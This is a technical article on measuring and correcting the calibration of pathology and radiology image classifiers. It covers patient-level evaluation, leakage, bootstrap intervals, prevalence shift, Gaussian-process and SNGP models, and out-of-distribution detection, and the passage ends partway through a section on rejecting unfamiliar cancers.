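Each case in a calibration measurement should be the unit on which someone acts. For a pathologist who uses the classifier to choose which slides to re-examine, that unit is the slide. For an oncologist who uses it to choose a treatment, it is the patient, so the patient's slides together have to yield one probability.

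That probability depends on which slides go into it. Koyun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Slide Selection Introduces Sampling-Induced Prediction Uncertainty in Digital Pathology AI*, tested six slide classifiers on 400 slides from 122 patients with breast cancer. The classifiers predicted molecular properties of the tumour, such as HER2 status, which affects the choice of drugs. Predictions changed markedly from slide to slide, and on each patient's least favourable slide the classifiers did little better than chance. A hospital could not pick that slide on purpose, because finding it requires knowing the patient's true status, but the result puts a limit on the harm from an unlucky choice. Pooling the patches from all of a patient's slides separated positive from negative patients better than using one slide per patient.

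Perfect calibration on single slides does not determine a patient's probability of tumour. Suppose 1,000 patients have five slides each, the classifier gives every slide a 5% chance of tumour, and 250 of the 5,000 slides do contain one. If the slides are independent, a patient's chance of having at least one tumour slide is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. If each patient's slides either all contain tumour or all lack it, the 250 slides belong to just 50 patients, and the chance is 5%. Slide-level calibration is the same in both cases. Slides from one patient usually resemble each other, so the actual chance tends to lie between these figures, and patient-level labels are needed to measure it. The same argument applies to inferring a slide's probability from its patches, which number in the thousands.

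### Splitting by patient

Each patient's images must all go into either the training data or the test data. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured what happens when they are divided between the two. They trained four networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One split kept each patient's slices together, while the other assigned slices individually, so nearly every patient had slices in both the training and test data.

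ResNet50's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.032 with the patients kept apart and 0.003 with the slices mixed (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.013 to 0.046). Mixing the slices cut the ECE of the other three networks by a factor of at least four. No two images in the dataset were identical, so removing duplicates would not have helped. Neighbouring slices share anatomy and scanner settings. Li and Oluwadare could not separate the effect of these similarities from that of recognising the patient, but neither would help a network with a new patient.

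The rule also covers anything fitted after training, such as a temperature or a conformal cut-off. If the patients used to fit it reappear in the test set, the calibration will look better than it is.

### From a diagram to a number

The evaluator next groups the test cases into bins by predicted probability and draws a *reliability diagram*, which plots the observed frequency of tumour in each bin against the mean predicted probability. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. The diagram should also show how many cases each bin holds. In *AHDMIL* (2025), which compares slide classifiers, nearly all the models' confidences on a kidney cancer dataset fall in the upper bins, so the rest of each curve depends on very few slides.

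The ECE is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The adaptive calibration error is the same average over bins with equal numbers of cases. The Brier score and log loss need no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (p_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl[\,y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of tumour for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the case has a tumour and 0 if it does not.

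The next table applies these measures to three made-up classifiers and 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. Classifier A gives every patient a 10% probability of cancer. Classifiers B and C separate the same 100 patients, 80 of whom have cancer, from the other 900, 20 of whom have it. B gives patients in the two groups probabilities that match the groups' true cancer rates, 80% and 2.2%. C gives them 99% and 0.1%.

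| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same probability for everyone | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| B: informative and calibrated | 0 | 0.036 | 0.146 |
| C: informative and overconfident | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.232 |

Classifier A is useless, yet its ECE is the same as B's and lower than C's. The Brier score correctly ranks A last but barely separates B from C, because squaring makes small calibration errors almost vanish. Log loss separates them clearly, since C gave 20 patients with cancer a 0.1% probability of having it, and each of them adds 6.9 to the sum. This sensitivity is also a weakness, because one such mistake in a test set of 129 slides raises the average by 0.05, and a single tumour given a probability of exactly zero makes the average infinite.

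Many studies compute ECE from the confidence in the predicted diagnosis, whichever diagnosis that is, and this can hide errors. Suppose 100 slides get a tumour probability of 80% and 90 of them contain tumour, while another 100 get 20% and 30 contain tumour. Every tumour probability is 10 points too low. But the classifier has 80% confidence in its diagnosis on all 200 slides, and it is right on 90 of the first group and 70 of the second, or 80% overall, so the ECE is zero. Something similar may have happened in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach biopsies. Its main slide classifier had an ECE of 0.053, but its probabilities of malignancy were too low by an average of 0.108.

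None of these summaries gives the direction of the error. To find it, the evaluator can fit a logistic regression to the test cases:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Perfect calibration corresponds to an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* compares several models that distinguish early cancer of the womb lining from a precancerous condition. The models' slopes were close to 1 on the training patients, 0.67 to 0.91 on test patients from the same source, and 0.13 to 0.84 on external ones. With an intercept of 0, a slope of 0.13 means a predicted probability of 95% corresponds to an observed frequency of 59%. The intercept and slope describe only a smooth overall trend, so they can be 0 and 1 even when the probabilities are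 too high in one range and too low in the next.

### How much of the error is noise

With 15 equal bins, the 129 test slides of CAMELYON16 give an average of 8.6 slides per bin. If the true frequency in a bin is 0.8, the observed frequency has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/8.6}$, or 0.14. A bin in which seven of nine slides contain tumour is compatible with true frequencies from about 45% to 94%.

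This noise doesn't cancel across bins, because the ECE adds up absolute values. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 98% confidence in its diagnosis on all 129 slides would still have an expected measured error of 0.010 with a single bin and 0.034 with 15 equal bins. *SGPMIL* reports errors of 0.020 or 0.021 for the three best methods on these slides. Real confidences vary between slides, which usually lowers the expected noise, but errors that small on 129 slides could be mostly chance.

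Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem by simulation. They generated a million test sets of 200 cases each from a perfectly calibrated model, and the ECE with 15 equal-width bins was consistently well above zero. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results. Roelofs and colleagues also propose adding bins only as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from one bin to the next. Their version identified the best recalibration method for seven of ten networks trained on everyday photographs, compared with three for the usual ECE.

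Bins can also be too wide. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that most confidences from image networks fall into one or two of 15 equal-width bins. The ECE can then be too low, because probabilities that are too high can cancel those that are too low within the same bin.

More patches from the same patients hardly reduce the noise. If each patient contributes $m$ patches and the errors of two patches from one patient have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ patches carry about as much information as

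$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100,000 patches from 40 patients and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 400. A million patches from the same 40 patients would still be worth about 400. A patch-level ECE can therefore look very precise and still change a lot with the next 40 patients.

A *bootstrap* by patient takes this into account:

1. Draw patients from the test set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
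2. Include all the slides of each patient drawn, twice if the patient comes up twice.
3. Compute the measure for every classifier on this sample, and the differences between classifiers.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Li and Oluwadare drew patients 5,000 times, separately within each tumour type to keep the mix of diagnoses fixed. Patients who are hard for one classifier to classify tend to be hard for the others, so comparing classifiers on the same draws removes much of this variation from the difference between them.

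The bootstrap is suitable for the Brier score and log loss if there are enough patients, but it is less reliable for ECE. Chance already inflates the original ECE estimate, and resampling adds more random variation. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) shows that bootstrap intervals miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. The paper instead derives an interval from a bias-corrected estimate of the squared error. If this interval includes zero, the test data are consistent with perfect calibration. The theory assumes independent cases, so it needs one prediction per patient. A rougher check is to draw artificial labels from the classifier's probabilities, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. If the real ECE lies well inside the range of simulated values, the check gives no evidence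 of miscalibration.

Many papers instead give a standard deviation over several training runs, which shows how much the result varies with retraining, not with the choice of test cases. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) notes that repeating the training with new random seeds adds no independent cases to its test set of 26 patients. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues report an ECE of 0.049 ± 0.004 on PCam, where the 0.004 is the spread across five fits tested on the same patches.

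Variation between training runs alone can be large enough to undermine a comparison. When Tchokponhoue and colleagues tested five Monte Carlo dropout models on the same CAMELYON17 slides, the mean log loss was 0.686, with a standard deviation of 0.299. This standard deviation is larger than the gap between dropout and any other method they compared, and it does not include variation from the choice of patients.

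### Calibration and error detection

A GP's standard deviation can rank every wrong prediction as more uncertain than every right one, even when its probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 slides right, each with 99% confidence and a standard deviation of 0.01, and 20 wrong, each with 95% confidence and a standard deviation of 0.03. A pathologist who rechecked the 20 slides with the highest standard deviations would catch every mistake. But if the 95% confidence were well calibrated, about 19 of those 20 diagnoses would be right, and in fact all 20 are wrong.

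This is why the higher standard deviations on misclassified slides in *SGPMIL* cannot support its claim of calibration. The classifier above overstates its accuracy by 18 points, yet it would also show a clear difference in this comparison. Multiplying all the standard deviations by ten would not change the result either. Any claim about calibration should rest on the slide-level calibration errors that *SGPMIL* also reports.

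Even for error detection, a statistically significant difference can be very small when the test set is large. Each PANDA test set in that paper has about 1,590 slides. If a quarter of them are misclassified, a difference of about 0.12 within-group standard deviations is significant at the 5% level. If scores are normally distributed, a difference that size gives a random misclassified slide a 53% chance of scoring higher than a random correct one. The real separation may be much better, but a significance test doesn't measure it. Tchokponhoue and colleagues also report a more useful figure, an effect size of 0.65 for their combined networks on PANDA, which corresponds to a chance of about 83%.

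In real data, too, methods with similar calibration can differ in how well their confidence separates correct from wrong predictions. In *When Foundation Models Disagree*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified kidney cancers with five pathology networks. They compared a plain average of the five with a method that bases its confidence score on how far the networks agree. Accuracy was practically equal. The plain average had the lower ECE, 0.034 compared with 0.042, but the difference is smaller than its standard deviation over the five folds, so the two methods are about equally calibrated. The agreement-based method is much better for choosing slides to review, because it gave a random correctly classified slide higher confidence than a random misclassified one 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the plain average.

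### Prevalence and the reference label

Calibration depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the patients have cancer, and a hospital then uses it where 10% do. If cancers look the same in both places, and so does healthy tissue, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of cancer by the ratio of the prevalence odds:

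$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the old and new prevalence. A predicted 80% has odds of 4, which the new prevalence divides by 9. The true probability is then 31%. The classifier hasn't changed and ranks patients just as well, but its high probabilities are now far too high. Research datasets often contain more cancers than a clinic would see, so a low ECE on such a set does not carry over. If the local prevalence is known, the evaluator can give the test cases weights that reproduce it before computing any measure.

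Prevalence also changes what counts as a good Brier score. A model that predicts the prevalence as every patient's probability scores $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. A score of 0.02 would therefore be excellent at 50% prevalence, but at 1% it would be worse than predicting the prevalence for everyone.

Errors in the labels distort the observed frequencies. If the reference diagnosis is wrong at random in 5% of cases, a group of slides with a true tumour frequency of 98% will show 93%, and a group with 2% will show 7%. A perfectly calibrated classifier will then look overconfident by about five percentage points in both groups. A classifier trained on labels with the same errors may instead match the distorted frequencies and appear perfectly calibrated.

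When pathologists disagree about a slide, there may be no agreed truth to measure calibration against. Suppose three out of five pathologists call each of 100 borderline slides malignant. A majority vote labels all 100 malignant, so a classifier that gives each slide a 60% probability of malignancy looks underconfident by 40 percentage points. Yet 60% is the right probability that a randomly chosen pathologist from the group would call such a slide malignant. The classifier's calibration therefore depends on whether its output is meant to predict one reader's opinion, the majority's, or the patient's later course. An evaluator with several readings per slide can compute the Brier score against the share of malignant votes and report calibration against single readers and the majority separately.

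Copying labels from patients to slides adds another kind of error. Koyun and colleagues note that a slide may show little sign of a molecular property even when the patient's label is correct. If a HER2-positive patient has one slide with almost no tumour, a low probability for that slide may be reasonable given the tissue, but it counts as an error. This is another reason to measure calibration on patients when the labels were assigned to patients.

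### How far recalibration helps

A hospital can correct much of this with its own cases. It fits the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ of the logistic regression above to those cases, then uses the regression to convert each new probability. If only the prevalence has changed, adjusting the intercept is enough. In the example of 50% and 10% prevalence, the intercept is $\ln(1/9)$, or −2.2. Temperature scaling adjusts only the slope. It leaves a probability of 50% unchanged and moves probabilities above and below 50% in opposite directions, so it cannot correct probabilities that are too low across the whole range. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* suggests temperature scaling for its low malignancy probabilities, but if they are too low on both sides of 50%, correcting them would also require an intercept.

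*Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* describes a similar drift. Its model predicts the score of a genetic test from tissue slides. On outside groups of patients, its predictions tended to be too high, by an amount that varied between groups. The paper corrects this with a linear rescaling that uses as few parameters as possible, which is sensible when local cases are scarce.

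Estimating even one parameter, the intercept, takes a fair number of patients. Its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$. An average $p(1-p)$ of 0.05 is plausible for a good classifier at 10% prevalence, and with 200 local patients it gives a standard error of 0.32. A recalibrated probability of 50% then has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. Halving the width takes four times as many patients. Patients with very low or very high probabilities add little to the sum, so a large screening population may contain little information for its size.

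With a GP, converting only the final probability leaves the predictive standard deviation on the old scale, so a referral rule that uses both would combine values on different scales. It is better to apply $a$ and $b$ to each sample of the latent function before the sigmoid, choose them so that the averaged probabilities fit the local labels, and compute the mean and standard deviation from the adjusted samples.

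Recalibration cannot separate two diseases that the classifier gives the same score. It corrects the average over local patients, and that average may hide opposite errors in younger and older patients or on two scanners. It also fits any mistakes in the local labels, so if the hospital's pathologists call too many borderline slides malignant, the recalibrated classifier will too.

### Studies that report intervals

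Five literature searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gives a confidence interval for the slide-level or patient-level calibration of a GP or other Bayesian classifier. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist, but the practice is not routine.

The closest studies measure calibration on single images. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.003 for a GP-based network on blood cells, compared with 0.004 for an ordinary network, but gives no interval for either. *iSight* (2026), which grades stained tissue, gives bootstrap intervals for its ECE, but its model isn't Bayesian.

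| Study | Classifier | Unit | Spread reported for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GP | Patch | Standard deviation over five runs |
| Meleti and Nirschl | Network with GP output layer | Single image | None |
| *SGPMIL* | GP attention | Slide | Standard deviation over folds or runs |
| Tchokponhoue and colleagues | Several, including a GP output layer | Slide | Standard deviation over five folds |
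| Shen and colleagues | Combined pathology networks | Slide | Standard deviation over five folds on most tasks |
| *iSight* | Ordinary network | Single image | Bootstrap confidence interval |
| Li and Oluwadare | Ordinary networks | MRI slice | Confidence interval from a bootstrap by patient |

Companies face a stricter standard than these papers meet. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals for the performance of AI devices submitted for approval, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026). They tested methods for computing these intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals can require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the measure. For most of the published GP classifiers, intervals could be computed without retraining by bootstrapping over patients,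 using the saved predictions and a record of which patient each image came from.

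## Testing the estimates at a new hospital and on unfamiliar images

When a hospital adopts a classifier developed elsewhere, most of its images show diseases from the training set but were made with a different stain or scanner. The classifier should still diagnose these, and its probabilities should still match how often it is right. A few images fall outside the task, such as a slide of bladder cancer submitted to a classifier for two types of lung cancer. Neither lung diagnosis can be right, so the classifier should flag the slide instead of answering. Flagging such images is called *out-of-distribution detection*.

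A good result on one of these tests can mean a bad result on the other. A detector that flags every slide from the new hospital's scanner does very well at spotting unfamiliar images, but the hospital then gets no diagnoses from the model.

A Gaussian process (GP) moves its probability towards 50% in both situations. This is appropriate for the bladder cancer, but for a familiar disease under a new stain it is appropriate only if accuracy falls by a matching amount, which the mathematics does not guarantee. For example, the attention model AGP became more uncertain on biopsies from another source, but its uncertainty separated right from wrong answers less well there.

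### A known task at an unseen hospital

Zheng and colleagues tested calibration on CAMELYON17-WILDS, a set of lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply about 302,000 training patches, a fourth supplies validation patches, and the fifth supplies 85,054 test patches. The task at every hospital is to say whether the centre of the patch contains tumour.

A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a network from scratch on data from three hospitals. The network correctly classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two.

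Networks pretrained on pathology images perform much better at a new hospital. *PRISM* fitted logistic regression to the frozen embeddings of eight networks and tested it on all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals. The average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general-purpose network, to 0.996 for Virchow2. Ranking patches well at an unseen hospital therefore doesn't require a GP, but it is harder to tell whether the probabilities are accurate.

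### Sampling the posterior

Zheng and colleagues start from the Phikon embeddings, compressed to 512 numbers. The full kernel matrix for 302,000 patches would take up about 730 GB, so they replace it with a product of two thin matrices:

$$K \approx LL^\top$$

where $L$ has one row per training patch and 200 columns, and takes up about 0.5 GB. The algorithm, *randomly pivoted Cholesky*, builds $L$ one column at a time from the kernel values between a chosen patch and all the others. It chooses patches at random but favours those that the earlier columns account for poorly. An accelerated version did this for the PCam training set in 16 seconds.

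The latent values of all the training patches can now be written as $f = L\nu$, where $\nu$ is a list of 200 numbers with independent standard normal priors. The posterior is

$$p(\nu \mid y) \;\propto\; e^{-\|\nu\|^2/2}\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\bigl(y_i\,(L\nu)_i\bigr)$$

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws samples from $p(\nu \mid y)$ by treating $\nu$ as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is $U(\nu) = -\log p(\nu \mid y)$, so probable values lie in the valleys.

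1. Give the ball a random push, $\rho$, drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. Follow its motion for 25 small steps. Each one adjusts $\rho$ to the slope of the landscape and moves $\nu$ in the direction of $\rho$.
3. Compare the total energy, $U(\nu) + \tfrac12\|\rho\|^2$, before and after. If it has risen by $\Delta$, accept the new position with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, and otherwise stay at the old one. If it hasn't risen, always accept.

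Exact simulation would keep the energy constant, so the method can move far in one round and most moves are still accepted. The third step corrects the simulation's small errors. After enough rounds, the samples follow the low-rank model's posterior, whatever its shape, whereas the variational GP has to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian.

Zheng and colleagues discard 1,000 warm-up rounds and keep the next 1,000 samples. Successive samples resemble each other, so on a 50,000-patch subset of PCam, 1,000 samples were equivalent to roughly 250 independent ones. That is plenty, because if a patch's probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across samples, the error in its average is about 0.006.

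To classify a new patch, they use the 200 chosen training patches as inducing points. Each sample of $\nu$ fixes the latent values at these points, and they use those values to draw one latent value for the new patch.

### The result and what produced it

The table gives the results at the unseen hospital. The variational GP and the small neural network use the same Phikon embeddings as the sampled GP, while the U-Net learns from raw pixels.

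| Classifier | ECE | Log loss | Tumour patches missed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.021 | 0.183 | 3.1% | 97.3% | 0.992 |
| Variational GP | 0.173 | 0.323 | 30.4% | 84.8% | 0.994 |
| Small neural network | 0.189 | 1.402 | 37.7% | 81.1% | 0.956 |
| U-Net | 0.092 | 0.505 | 21.7% | 81.7% | 0.893 |

The sampled GP has an eighth of the variational GP's expected calibration error (ECE) and misses a tenth as many tumour patches. The variational GP has a slightly higher AUC, so it ranks tumour patches above normal ones at least as well. It misses more of them because the 50% cut-off is too high for the probabilities it predicts.

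The error rates confirm that the variational GP and the small neural network gave tumour probabilities that were generally too low at this hospital. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, explains that each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so the overall error is the average of the error rates on the two types. Missed tumours account for the variational GP's entire error, which means it wrongly marked almost no normal patches as tumour. The small neural network shows the same pattern. The sampled GP's errors were better balanced, with about 2.3% of normal patches wrongly marked as tumour.

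Zheng and colleagues do not report results for another cut-off, but they can be estimated from the AUC. If the scores of tumour and normal patches were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.994 would correspond to about 96% accuracy at the best cut-off. At a cut-off with 2.3% false positives, the variational GP would miss about 6% of tumour patches instead of 30.4%. This estimate is probably pessimistic, since the same calculation gives 8% for the sampled GP, which missed only 3.1%. Changing the cut-off could therefore remove most of the reported gap.

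That adjustment needs labelled patches from the new hospital, or at least from one that differs from the training hospitals in the same way. Temperature scaling would not be enough, because it never moves a probability across 50%. In *PRISM*, a temperature fitted at the source hospital even made calibration at the target hospital worse in 16% of runs. The sampled GP needed no local labels, because its ordinary 50% cut-off worked at this hospital.

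The reason it worked is less clear. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the variational posterior is too narrow, which would make its predictions overconfident. But this can't explain the missed tumours, because when the latent value is roughly Gaussian, a patch's probability is above 50% exactly when its latent mean is above zero, whatever the variance. The two GPs must therefore have had different latent means.

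A closer match to the exact GP posterior may not explain the gain either. If it did, calibration error should have fallen as the kernel approximation became more exact, but in the PCam tests it rose slightly. Zheng and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, so the results hardly prove that a more accurate approximation worsens calibration.

Other differences between the two GPs could also explain the result. Training adjusted the variational GP's kernel settings and the positions of its 512 inducing points, while the sampled GP had a fixed kernel and 200 fixed points. Training may have fitted the variational GP's settings too closely to the three training hospitals. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the inference method. Fitting a variational GP with the sampled GP's kernel and inducing points would isolate it and take only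 minutes.

### Confident mistakes and few slides

Despite its low calibration error, the sampled GP must have been almost certain about some of the patches it got wrong. It was right on 97.3% of patches and had a log loss of 0.183, while a classifier with the same accuracy that gave every patch 97.3% confidence would have a log loss of 0.124. Only mistakes made with near certainty can raise the average that far. A pathologist who rechecked the least confident patches would miss these mistakes. Zheng and colleagues do not measure error detection, so it is unclear how many there are.

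The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes. *PRISM* adds that each hospital's tumour patches are mostly in two or three slides. If the errors of two patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1, the test set provides about as much information as 100 independent patches. As on PCam, the reported standard deviation (0.001 for the calibration error) measures only the variation between repeated fits.

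Results at one unseen hospital are also weak evidence about results at the next. In *PRISM*, average calibration error varied about twice as much with the hospital where a classifier was tested as with the hospital where it was trained (standard deviations of 0.043 and 0.020). Holding out each of the five hospitals in turn for testing would show whether the sampled GP's advantage holds across hospitals.

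Finally, the benchmark has a far higher proportion of tumour patches than a pathologist would see. According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), about 95% of the patches in a slide are negative. A patch that should get a 50% probability in the balanced test set should get only 5% when one patch in 20 is tumour. The sampled GP's well-calibrated probabilities would therefore be too high on real slides, and the variational GP's low ones might be more accurate.

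Even the accuracy ranking of the two classifiers changes. If the error rates stayed the same, the variational GP would classify just over 98% of patches correctly, compared with 97.7% for the sampled GP. On a healthy slide of 10,000 patches, the sampled GP would wrongly mark about 230 as tumour, while the variational GP would mark very few. But the variational GP would still miss 30% of tumour patches, which might include the whole of a small metastasis. Patch-level results cannot show which classifier serves patients better, because that depends on how the patches combine into a diagnosis.

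### A Gaussian-process layer that flags foreign images

Handling images from outside the task requires measuring their distance from the training data. Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020) introduced the *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) for this purpose in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP changes two parts of an ordinary network and trains all of it together.

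The first change limits how much the network can distort distances. Many image networks consist of blocks that add a correction to their input, $x + g(x)$. If the correction never changes by more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the change in the input, then after $B$ blocks

$$(1-\alpha)^B\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

*Spectral normalisation* enforces the limit. During training, it estimates each layer's largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch any distance, and scales down the weights if this value exceeds a chosen bound. With eight blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance between two images may still shrink to 0.4% of its original value or grow to 26 times that value. The guarantee rules out complete collapse, but it does not cover layers that shrink the image.

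The second change replaces the output layer with a GP, approximated by *random Fourier features*. The network's embedding $h$ goes through $D$ cosine waves with fixed random frequencies $W$ and offsets $b$:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(b - Wh)$$

For two nearby embeddings the waves are in step, and the product $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ is close to 1. For distant ones the waves cancel out and the product is close to zero. With enough waves the product approximates the radial basis function kernel, so a linear model on $\phi$ behaves like a GP. Its latent mean is $\phi^\top\hat\beta$, where $\hat\beta$ holds the trained weights, and the Laplace approximation gives the variance:

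$$v = \phi_*^\top\Bigl(I + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\phi_*, \qquad w_i = \hat p_i\,(1-\hat p_i)$$

Here $\phi_*$ is the value of $\phi$ for the new image, and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability for training image $i$. The sum builds up batch by batch during the last pass through the training data, so the method needs no $N \times N$ matrix. Each new image requires one pass through the network.

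The variance depends on the weights $w_i$ as well as on distance. A training image with a predicted probability of 50% counts 250 times as much as one with 99.9%. A region full of confidently classified training images can therefore keep a fairly high variance.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network, but notes that it doesn't capture the uncertainty that arises because training could have reached different solutions. A second training run might learn different features and different distances between images.

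### Blood cells and amyloid plaques

Meleti and Nirschl compared SNGP with a plain network and Monte Carlo dropout. They trained one set of models on images of white blood cells and another on images of brain sections with amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. They then mixed in images from other datasets and measured the chance that a random image from another dataset got lower confidence than a random familiar one. A chance of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

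| Trained on | Foreign images | Plain network | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells from another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Amyloid plaques | Amyloid plaques from another dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Amyloid plaques | Colorectal tissue | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
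| Amyloid plaques | Blood cells | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.856 |

The plain network trained on blood cells usually assigned higher confidence to images of heart muscle than to images of blood cells. Dropout barely helped, while SNGP separated the two kinds of image perfectly. SNGP took 0.213 milliseconds per image, only slightly more than the plain network's 0.191, while ten dropout passes took 1.460.

This difference did not appear in calibration on familiar images, where the three methods' expected calibration errors were within 0.001 of each other on both tasks. A developer who checked only these figures would have had no reason to prefer SNGP.

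The exception is the second amyloid dataset, where SNGP scored 0.448, slightly below chance. On average, the model assigned slightly higher confidence to these plaques than to those in its own test set. Meleti and Nirschl point out that the two datasets show the same kind of plaque, share class labels, and differ by only 56.5 on a standard measure of the difference between image collections, compared with more than 200 for the other pairs.

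Low separation here is not necessarily a fault, because these images belong to the task. If the classifier diagnoses plaques from the new hospital as accurately as those from the original one, it should be equally confident about both. Flagging the new images would then send correct diagnoses to a pathologist for unnecessary review.

In the theory behind SNGP, Liu and colleagues prove that an even split between diagnoses minimizes the worst-case error for an image outside the training domain. With two diagnoses, a 50% prediction has a squared error of 0.25 whichever is true, while a 97% prediction has an error of 0.94 if it is wrong. But the proof assumes that the truth could be as different as possible from the model's answer. They note that a less even prediction is sensible when the new images are closely related to a known class, as when a model trained on trucks is given an image of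 a pickup truck.

Meleti and Nirschl do not report the model's accuracy on the foreign plaques, so it is unclear whether 0.448 is harmless. The model's confidence was justified if its accuracy was 98%, as on its own test set, but it was overconfident if the accuracy was 80%.

The blood cells from another laboratory also belong to the task, yet SNGP separated them from its own test images with a score of 0.981. If the classifier is accurate on these cells, this high score is a drawback, because a hospital with the other laboratory's microscope would get needless warnings on most of its images. Detection scores for a dataset with the same task are hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy on that dataset.

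### Whole slides of lung cancer

In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SNGP into TRUECAM, a system that diagnoses patients from whole slides. It distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer. In its main version, an SNGP based on the Inception-v3 network classifies each patch of a slide, and the system averages over patches and slides to get the patient's probability.

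TRUECAM adds three safeguards. It drops patches that are ambiguous between the two cancers, rejects slides that look unfamiliar, and applies conformal prediction to the remaining patients. If a patient's prediction set contains both cancers, the system gives no diagnosis.

Conformal prediction takes the probabilities from the GP layer and sets its cut-off using 100 patients with known diagnoses. It doesn't use the GP's standard deviation, which serves only as one of two possible scores for rejecting foreign slides. Rejecting these slides matters because the conformal guarantee requires new patients to resemble those 100 patients.

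On slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), adding the GP layer alone raised patient-level accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%. The plain network misdiagnosed 14 of the 89 test patients. With the GP layer, the other safeguards and a coverage target of 95%, that number fell to fewer than four, but about 15 patients got no diagnosis.

A stricter target gives far fewer patients a single diagnosis. At 99% coverage, conformal prediction on the GP layer cut the error rate among patients with a single diagnosis from about one in eight to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues report that this version gave about six more correct single diagnoses than dropout, an increase of 23.4%. That implies roughly 30 correct single diagnoses among the 89 patients, so well over half did not receive one.

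Zhang and colleagues also applied the Inception-based models to a second collection, CPTAC, without retraining them. The GP layer was 7.2% more accurate there than the plain network and 4.9% more accurate than dropout, which is good evidence that its diagnoses transfer better. The conformal coverage on CPTAC was also on target, but this is little evidence of transfer because Zhang and colleagues recalculated the cut-off from 100 CPTAC patients. A hospital without local labels would have to use the old cut-off, with no guarantee of the intended coverage.

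### Rejecting the wrong cancers

To test the rejection step, Zhang and colleagues added 631 patients with cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, uterus or eye. Most had bladder cancer, which can closely resemble poorly differentiated lung cancer, so this test is harder than telling heart muscle from blood cells.

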